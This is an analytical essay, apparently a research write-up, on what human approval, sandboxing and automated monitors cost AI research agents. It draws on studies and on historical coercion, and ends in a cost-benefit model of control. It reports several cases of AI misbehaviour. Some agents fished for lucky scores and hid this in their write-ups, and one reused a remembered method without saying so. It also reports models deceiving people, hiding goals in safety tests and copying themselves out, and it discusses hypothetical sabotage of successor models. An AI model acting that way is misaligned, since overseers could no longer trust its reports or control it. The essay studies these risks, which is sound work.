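An agent waiting for approval uses time but almost no computing power. A laboratory that runs many agents can give the idle computers to another agent, so the approver's attention becomes the scarce resource. At two minutes per decision, a task that needs 20 approvals takes 40 minutes of the approver's time. A hundred such tasks a day would take 67 hours, or more than eight people's full-time work.

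An average wait of 15 minutes also applies only when somebody is at work to approve requests. A request made at 7 p.m. may wait 14 hours, until 9 the next morning, which is longer than the 20 daytime waits combined.

Records of waiting times leave out the experiments that an agent never tried. If a request takes 15 minutes and may be refused, an agent with a deadline may do better to test its idea on a small dataset it already has than to ask for a larger one. The study would be weaker, but the records would show no delay or refusal.

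Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an August 2026 test of 18 models, suggests what an approver might refuse. The agents had to find ways to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as few training steps as possible. Their rulebook slightly overestimated how much results varied by chance. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself, and this was more common among the best runs. The most successful model, Claude Fable 5, also made progress by testing pairs of changes that had each made results worse alone. A busy approver could easily have thought that the repeated measurements were wasteful and that the failed changes weren't worth testing again.

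### What people do with approval prompts

The best figures on approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having Claude write and run software. By default, it used to ask users to approve actions such as running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. But when Claude showed them a plan for the work, they rejected it 39% of the time.

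Most of the commands were probably harmless, so people could have read them all and still approved 97%. To test whether people were reading, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Someone who had to approve all 200 steps of the research task would reach 50 requests a quarter of the way through.

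The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Even so, these approvals seem to have taken time without preventing much harm. The share of problems they prevented, which is *m* in Friebel and colleagues' formula for when a check is worth having, was only 0.136.

Anthropic has since replaced most of the requests with an automated check, which blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's systems. The check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. The programmer Simon Willison points out that it let the other 11% through, though he agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe.

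An automated check also causes much less delay. The monitor that Anthropic uses for its own AI agents blocks about one action in 47,000, so about one in 235 tasks of 200 steps would include a block. Blocks are more common at the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included at least one. Claude can usually find another way to continue after a block.

Among business customers, people who used the automated check produced about 25% more pull requests (batches of finished code submitted for others to accept). If the approval requests caused the whole difference, they had been reducing output by about 20%, since 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2. This is probably the closest thing we have to a measurement of how much approval requests lower performance, but it is weak evidence because customers chose whether to adopt the check, and the keenest programmers may have adopted it first. The number of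 pull requests is also a poor measure of their quality.

A quarter of interactive sessions already began in a mode that skipped the requests, and about half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance. The five-hour delay in the table would therefore be rare in ordinary use, because people would turn the control off first.

As users gain experience, they seem to stop approving every action and instead step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* finds that new users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work Claude does between one user message and the next. Some of the difference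 may also come from impatient or nervous users quitting before they gained that much experience.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a 15-minute wait would be 20 times as long. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because the rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. That is plausible, but users may also have started to bring longer tasks.

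### Limits that cost little or helped

Some blocks protect the research itself. During one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 groups of processes and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI. The automated check flagged the commands before they ran. A 15-minute wait is short compared with the days of training a researcher could lose to such a mistake.

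Prime Intellect put its agents in a sandbox without internet access, partly because agents in its earlier experiments had focused too much on other people's submissions. From a few trial runs with a tool for finding papers, the company concluded that cutting off access made the models "slightly more creative". The best agent still closed 82% of the gap between the starting method and the human record, although none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

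A few runs can't show whether the sandbox raised or lowered performance. After a day, two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 training steps, while the best model had saved 280. Chance alone could therefore hide a performance loss of nearly a fifth, or make one appear where there was none.

Prime Intellect also restricted how agents could claim a record. They had to train the model eight times from starting conditions they could not change, and the average result had to beat the target by a set margin. In earlier experiments, agents had passed the statistical test by exploiting the number of attempts. The rule uses more computing power, but without it some of the apparent progress would have been luck.

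### How well AI agents do open-ended research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Both models had been trained too early to have seen the published method. Each worked in a sandbox without internet access, with 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to improve on.

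On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only legitimate improvements, the figure fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

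Step-by-step approval is difficult when an agent repeats identical runs to fish for a lucky score, because the best agents in Prime Intellect's test also repeated identical runs, to measure random variation. An approver who saw only the command could not tell which the agent was doing. A reviewer can check afterwards by comparing the write-up with the full list of runs to see how the agent used the results. A rule like Prime Intellect's would also have made fishing for a lucky score nearly useless.

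The lack of internet access explains little of the shortfall, because Fable 5 still did not match the original result when Epoch AI gave it the text of the human paper. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the paper in training, scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method from memory, without disclosing this, but it also fell short. Anthropic's deliberate limits on Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, reported by Kirgis and colleagues, may have mattered more than the lack of internet access. Those limits could be a capability tax in their own right. They evidently did not affect all such work, though, since Fable 5 came first in Prime Intellect's test.

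Kirgis and colleagues ran a more open-ended test with far fewer restrictions. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, additional GPU time and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, and rejected both.

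The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken GPU environments and running hundreds of experiments, but they showed poor judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that did not work and concluded that no such signal could exist, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, neither agent seems to have faked or hidden results. Both dropped their ambitious initial claims when the evidence went against them.

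The graders may have been harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the questions in their own way. But Kirgis and colleagues found similar failures when they repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software.

A five-hour delay would have made little difference to these agents. An agent loses work to a delay only if it would have made good use of the time, and one of them declared its paper finished seven hours before its deadline. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, used up its budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Waiting for approval would not have used any of that budget.

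AI companies describe more success with their own research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic says people now make fewer than 10% of the decisions about direction in incremental work. These claims are compatible with the failed papers if most of the companies' research has a clear target. However, the claims come from companies that sell the models, and the outside tests used models that those companies have since replaced.

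### Would review improve the work?

In Kirgis and colleagues' study, a second AI agent reviewed each draft as a conference referee would, and the research agents could also send drafts to outside AI reviewing tools. The internal reviewer never accepted either paper, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The research agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but neither started over, although both had time to.

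The criticism may have failed because it came as advice and left the agent to decide which points mattered. A human supervisor could have told the agent, five hours in, to go back to exploring. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so people evidently do exercise judgement when they see a plan instead of a single command. Reviewing the plan for the 200-step task would require one 15-minute wait instead of 20 such waits. That would take up about 2% of the time before a fixed deadline, and rescuing a single project could make up for the delay many times over.

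Simple fact-checking did improve the papers. Subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent, which had orders to double-check their results, caught every case before the final draft. The checking used some computing power.

Human guidance may add little where a benchmark can score the results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce problems such as deception in other models. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve the results. If an agent can test an idea in about an hour, it has less need of a supervisor's opinion. In open-ended research, finding out whether an idea works may take months, so judgement in choosing ideas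 matters more. But a wrong refusal, like the advice that Capecchi ignored, also takes longer to discover.

### Teams with a safety lead

Who has the authority to fix a problem may matter more than how many people or agents review the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, which was impossible.

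Teams usually sacrificed more patients to save money than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program. The gaps for two less capable models were only 1 and 5 points. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, so the size of the problem is hard to predict.

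Agents in teams tended to check only their own part. They tested the whole program less often, and when they noticed that it was missing sick patients, they were less likely to fix it. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically account for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, although they may not have caused all of it. They explain much less of the gap on the news task.

Requiring programmers to get a reviewer's approval did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager did not reliably help either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked better, especially when the manager also wrote a document setting out what a safe system had to do. With both measures, the teams came close to the single agent on the two programming tasks for nearly every model.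 Appointing a safety lead gave an agent more authority, as the experiment with Pakistani procurement officers did for people.

Srinivasan and colleagues measured task performance, but their measure doesn't show whether restrictions made the agents less capable. Their "business score" for the sepsis program rises as costs fall. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and sending one home costs $500, so a program that sends everyone home gets a perfect score of 1 and catches nobody. A program that treats 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in a test group of 100, and no one else, costs $1,445 per patient and scores 0.73. It scores lower because treatment is expensive, not because the program is worse. A test for lost capability would compare how many sick patients each team's program caught at the same cost.

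In another test, teams wrote consulting proposals, and another AI model rated the proposals for ethics and for qualities such as innovation. This comes closer to measuring the quality of open-ended work, but writing a proposal doesn't involve running an experiment that could prove it wrong.

### Why nobody has measured the tax on open-ended research

No published study has measured how much sandboxing, approval or review lowers an AI agent's performance on open-ended research. The figures from Claude Code are about programming, and Prime Intellect's few runs with internet access were informal. Epoch AI's agents had no internet access while Kirgis and colleagues' agents did, but the tasks and models also differed, so we can't determine the effect of access by comparing the two tests.

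The calculation also requires a baseline above zero. Kirgis and colleagues' nearly unrestricted agents produced no papers that experts would accept, so restrictions could not lower their performance on that measure.

Better agents would make the measurement possible, but it would still be expensive. Suppose that agents working freely wrote an acceptable paper 30% of the time and that approval rules cut this to 24%, a relative drop of 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an experimenter would need about 850 runs with the rules and 850 without. At $3,000 each, the runs would cost about $5 million, and experts would have to read 1,700 papers.

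A scored task needs fewer runs, and it can include the people who supervise the agents. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from the AI evaluation group METR, describes a pilot in which people used one of two randomly assigned Claude models to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as the others did in eight hours. An experimenter could use the same design to assign approval rules instead of models. According to The Decoder, an earlier METR study measured only AI working alone, and its curve for people and AI working together was hypothetical.

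Repeating Kirgis and colleagues' test could give a first estimate for open-ended questions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the team plans to repeat it regularly. The team could give each question to several agents, let a human supervisor reject the plans of half of them, and ask graders who don't know which papers came from that half to score every paper. Scores from 1 to 6 would reveal smaller differences than accept-or-reject decisions, and would show whether the supervisor had made the work better or worse.

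## Which costs of coercion would carry over to AI

Nobody has measured the capability tax on open-ended AI research, and the historical cases can indicate its size only if the causes that lowered people's performance could also affect an AI system. Some could not, such as the hunger that lowered prisoners' output in German war factories. A model with the same computing power runs at the same speed however its developer treats it. Other causes depended less on what the worker was like. A Pakistani procurement officer waiting for an approval lost time whether or not he resented the wait, and an AI agent waiting for an approval loses time too.

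### Anxiety

A threat can make a worker careless through fear only if it triggers some state that changes how they work. A pattern in a model's activations could do as much damage as a feeling if it had the same effect on the work, even if the model felt nothing. Current models have such patterns, but so far the damage looks more like a loss of honesty than the loss of skill that Fenoaltea described. For example, Claude cheated more after researchers steered it towards desperation.

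The state is also easier to end in an AI. A frightened craftsman returns the next morning to the same overseer with the same memories, but a developer can stop a session that has gone badly and give the task to a new one, with a neutral summary of what failed. This would work less well if AI agents kept long records of their failures or went on learning while they worked.

### Withheld effort and sabotage

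An unfree worker does as little as possible because the owner takes everything that extra effort produces. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* predicts the same of AGI, which it defines as AI that has human-level intelligence and agency and sometimes pursues goals people do not want.

An AI system would not be lazy just because it had its own goals. People gain from resting because effort tires them, but an AI system doesn't tire, so it would gain from idling only if it could spend the time on something it valued more. Suppose a model's main goal is to prove theorems, but its developer has it write advertisements. Writing them badly would not give it time for theorems, because the developer decides what the model works on next.

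Sabotage is more plausible, because it requires only one task whose success would harm the system's goals. A model with the goal of avoiding replacement might spoil work on its successor and do everything else well. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites experiments by Meinke and colleagues in which models deceived people when this served a goal they had in that session. A model can therefore work against its overseer without a lasting goal. The paper also cites Greenblatt and colleagues, who found that models may hide unwanted goals during safety tests, which is closer to evidence of lasting goals.

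If sabotage of this kind happened in practice, performance would be normal on most tasks and poor on a few, many of them in AI safety research, where it is hard to tell sabotage from honest failure. An average over many tasks would hide the problem. The sabotage would count towards the capability tax only if control had caused it, for example by giving the model a reason to disable its monitor. If the model would have spoiled its successor anyway, that would instead be a reason to control it.

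Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope doubt that developers would be stuck with such goals. Byrnes (2023) quotes much of their argument in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. They argue that developers can read every weight in a model and calculate which changes will produce the behaviour they want, while parents can shape a child's brain only from outside, with examples, rewards and punishments. If a model were secretly planning to kill its developer, Belrose and Pope expect that training would dismantle the plan and reuse its circuitry to improve performance. Their essay is mainly about safety, but this argument also implies that a hidden hostile goal takes up capacity the model could use for its work.

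Byrnes objects that people can keep a secret desire for years while thinking about other things, without their brains overwriting it. He finds much of the essay plausible for systems trained like today's language models, but expects future AI to learn continuously, as people do. Belrose replied that developers could let such a system learn in different settings and test what it became. *quick takes on ai is easy to control* separately objects that having a model's weights is very different from understanding them.

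Anthropic's experiments support part of each view. Better training examples removed most of the misbehaviour in its tests, and slaveholders had no such direct way to change what people wanted. But some misbehaviour remained, and the results leave out any misbehaviour the tests failed to detect.

### Skills and risky ideas

A coerced mechanic may refuse to learn a skill that would mainly benefit his master. He can do this only if he has some choice about what he learns and expects to be there when the skill is used. A current model has almost no such choice because its developer picks the training tasks.

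One possible exception is that a model would not get better at a certain kind of solution if it never attempted it, because reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. To avoid a skill on purpose, the model would need to recognise that it was in training and have a goal that the skill threatened. Windfall Trust reports that current systems sometimes hide their abilities until they are free of close supervision, which is similar, but those systems have already acquired the abilities they hide.

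Caution about risky ideas depends even less on the worker's psychology. A scientist avoids a risky project because she remembers what happened to colleagues whose projects failed, and she wants to keep her job. Training can give a model the same habit without memory or fear. Suppose a known method works 60% of the time, while a new one works 10% of the time but is worth 20 times as much when it succeeds. If every success scores one point, the known method averages 0.6 points and the new one 0.1, so training favours the known method. If the score reflects the value of the result, the new method averages 2 points and training favours it instead.

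Such caution can also arise without tight control, as one of Kirgis and colleagues' nearly unrestricted agents also stopped exploring early. Developers can counter it in a way that no laboratory director can, by running 100 copies of an agent and giving each a different project that is unlikely to succeed. If each project had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 99% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

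### Telling overseers what they want to hear

Flattery requires only an overseer who controls the rewards and cannot check the answers. The doctors in Soviet camps kept quiet about starvation because they had reason to be afraid, but a model can learn to give the expected answer from its training scores alone. Current systems already do something similar when they flatter users or overstate their results.

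Fear of the overseer could also make an AI system dishonest if it had lasting goals. Matthew Barnett argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that a system whose owner can shut it down or modify it has a reason to pretend that it shares the owner's goals. If it could own property and make contracts, it could pursue its own goals openly and would have less reason to hide them. Barnett's argument is mainly about safety, and it covers productivity only through the gains from trading with such systems. Legal freedom also would not remove flattery that came from training, because the model would still have learned from the same scores.

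In a comment on the post, Byrnes compares the proposal to stopping burglars from sneaking around by handing them the money. An AI allowed to own property might still want to do something illegal, such as evade taxes, and would look for ways to do it secretly. Barnett replies that people with very different values usually cooperate because institutions make cooperation worthwhile. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would do better to buy them than to steal them and risk being switched off. Byrnes thinks this overlooks how much human society depends on most people wanting to fit in, which an AI might not want.

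### Flight and confinement

When a slave escaped, the owner lost a worker. If a model copied itself to an outside server, the developer would still have the original and so would not be short of labour, though the copy might cause the developer serious harm. To stay free, the copy would need somewhere to run and a way to pay for computing power.

Windfall Trust lists models' attempts to copy themselves to external servers among the ways current systems resist being turned off. The AI agents that broke out of a closed environment in 2026 were trying to pass a test, so their escape is only weak evidence that they had any other goal. Slaveholders who refused to let skilled people find their own employers gave up better work to prevent escapes. A developer who denies an agent internet access may also give up better work, even if no model ever escapes.

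Confinement can also keep talent from its most valuable work, a cost that would carry over to AI only partly. Windfall Trust doubts that OpenAI would let its best models do research for Anthropic, even if they were worth more there, and warns that an AGI Einstein might end up in customer service. This resembles the loss that Allen and colleagues estimate from keeping enslaved people in the cotton fields. But the same model can answer customers and do physics at the same time, so the scarce resource is computing power, which already has a price. The remaining loss comes from bans on particular uses, such as Anthropic's limits on using Claude Fable 5 for advanced AI research.

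A worker with no good alternative is usually easier to threaten, but a threat works only if obedience avoids the harm. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AGI would expect its owner to switch it off or reprogram it if its goals were even partly unwanted, so the threat of further penalties would deter it very little. If it expected a 90% chance of shutdown however well it behaved, threatening certain shutdown for disobedience would raise that chance by only 10 percentage points. Random arrests weakened the threat of Stalin's camps in the same way. Salib and Goldstein's argument is about violent conflict, not output, and applies only to an AI whose goals last beyond a single session.

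### Guards and unnecessary rules

The cost of guards would carry over to AI because it depends on whether the overseer trusts the worker. Windfall Trust expects punishment and surveillance to be more difficult and expensive for AGI than for people. That seems wrong for simple actions, which Anthropic already checks automatically. Copying also spreads the cost of any change a developer makes to the model itself, so a $10 million training programme costs $10 per copy if there are a million copies. Expert judgement does not get cheaper this way, so guards should get cheaper mainly for work that is already easy to monitor.

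In *The Future of Slavery*, the economist Robin Hanson compares the efficiency of "full control", in which an owner dictates a slave's actions and enforces obedience with pain, with that of looser arrangements, which leave the slave some discretion and income or demand little beyond a fixed payment. Full control could raise output in simple jobs, at the victims' expense, but Hanson argues that it is inefficient in complex jobs, which depend on motivation, attention and creativity.

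He applies this to "ems", hypothetical copies of human brains running on computers. He expects most of their jobs to be complex, and thinks that debt would motivate them at least as well as slavery would. Ems would have human memories, moods and ambitions, so his claim about their productivity applies to language models only to the extent that the models have something similar.

Another of Hanson's arguments does not depend on what the worker is like. In *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition*, he concludes from a collection of slaveholders' advice to one another that most of their rules had little to do with preventing shirking, theft or escape. Those rules covered when enslaved people slept, whom they married, what they wore and which church they attended. Hanson suspects that people with power over others manage them too closely, partly to display dominance. AI developers could make the same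 mistake out of habit or caution, as the German bakery chain did with its checklists.

Hanson expects a more competitive world to have more of this control if it is efficient and less if it isn't. Competition is an unreliable test for AI, because it would remove not only rules that waste a developer's time but also rules that slow the developer down and protect everyone else.

### Pay and legal rights

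Buck Shlegeris, whom Barnett names as an advocate of AI control, replied that developers could both pay AI systems and control them, just as banks pay tellers but make it hard for them to steal. Barnett answered that a promise of payment means little to a system with no legal right to the money. Shlegeris agreed that legal rights would help but noted that governments can take them away. A Roman slave saving to buy his freedom ran a similar risk of losing what he had earned.

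The two were arguing about safety and fairness rather than output. Payment could improve an AI system's work only if the system wanted something money can buy, knew while working that payment had been promised, and expected to be running when the money arrived. Current models meet these conditions poorly, if at all.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AGI the legal rights to hold property, make contracts and sue. They model humans and AGI as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to enforce it. But smaller contracts, such as one exchanging computing power for a cancer cure, could make continued trade worth more than an attack. Higher output matters in this argument mainly because it gives both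 sides a reason to keep the peace.

In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that companies would have more commercial reason to align AI systems if those systems could demand wages. *The case for AI property rights* explains that only aligned systems would choose to repay the companies that trained them. Any improvement in the work would then come from better training, not from the system's gratitude or extra effort.

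Only Windfall Trust makes productivity its main argument for rights. It predicts that AGI would work harder, invent more and find more valuable work if it could keep some of what it produced. Besides Russian serfdom, it cites East German energy workers, who were less than half as productive as West German ones. It also cites private plots in the Soviet Union, which made up 3% of sown land but produced 40 to 60% of the country's food. Neither comparison isolates the effect of coercion, because the two Germanys also differed in equipment, and Soviet households used their plots mainly for vegetables and livestock, which need a lot of labour but little land.

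Windfall Trust acknowledges that rights would give AI systems a share of the economy. If AI systems consumed half of all output, people would break even only once the economy was twice as large as it would have been without AI rights. That would take about 72 years if rights raised annual growth from 3% to 4%, and about nine years if they raised it from 20% to 30%. The argument therefore depends on a large effect on growth, for which the historical cases are weak evidence.

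### When control is worth its cost

Let *V* be the value of some AI research, *t* the capability tax and *K* the cost of running the controls. Control pays when the expected harm it prevents is greater than

*tV* + *K*

If the research is worth $100 million and controls reduce that value by 10%, the loss is $10 million. If the controls also cost $5 million, they are worth having only if they prevent more than $15 million of expected harm. Cutting the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1% would meet that threshold by preventing $20 million of expected harm, but cutting it from 2% to 1% would prevent only $10 million.

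No such calculation could justify coercing a person. The formula leaves out harm to the worker, which is acceptable for an AI system only if control does not harm it. If control does harm the system, that harm also counts against using control.

The answer also depends on which kind of research the tax affects. Suppose $60 million of the research is easy to score and $40 million is open-ended, and the running costs split the same way. The table shows how much harm, in millions of dollars, control would have to prevent to be worthwhile.

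| | Scored work | Open-ended work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% tax on everything | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| 10% tax on open-ended work only | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 25% tax on open-ended work only | 3 | 12 | 15 |

The first and last rows have the same total but lead to different decisions. If control prevented $8 million of harm in each kind of work, a developer should control only the open-ended work in the first case and only the scored work in the last. But the harm may not be evenly divided. If $14 million of it came from open-ended work, where sabotage is hardest to detect, control would be worth its cost there even with a 25% tax.

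Competition raises the threshold for a developer whose rival uses no controls. Suppose whoever finishes first also wins a $40 million contract, and the controls reduce the developer's chance of winning from 50% to 30%. The developer then loses another $8 million on average, so its threshold rises to $23 million.

Society does not lose that $8 million, because the rival gets the contract. But if a win by the rival would cause $20 million more harm, the 20-point shift adds $4 million in expected harm and raises society's threshold to $19 million. Requiring the same controls of both developers would restore the even chances and bring the threshold back to $15 million.

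The calculation so far assumes that uncontrolled research is worth its full value. Suppose instead that people have to recheck or discard so much of it that it is worth only $80 million, and that control makes the results fully trustworthy. The controlled research is then worth $90 million after the tax, or $85 million after running costs, so control pays even if it prevents no accidents. On these figures, this is true whenever distrust reduces the value of uncontrolled work by more than 15%.

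Controls that catch only half of the bad results are less attractive. If distrust still takes 10% off the value of the controlled work, that work is worth $81 million, or $76 million after running costs, so control has to prevent at least $4 million of other harm to be worthwhile. The type of control also matters, because auditing an agent's experiments can make its results easier to trust but cutting off its internet access cannot.
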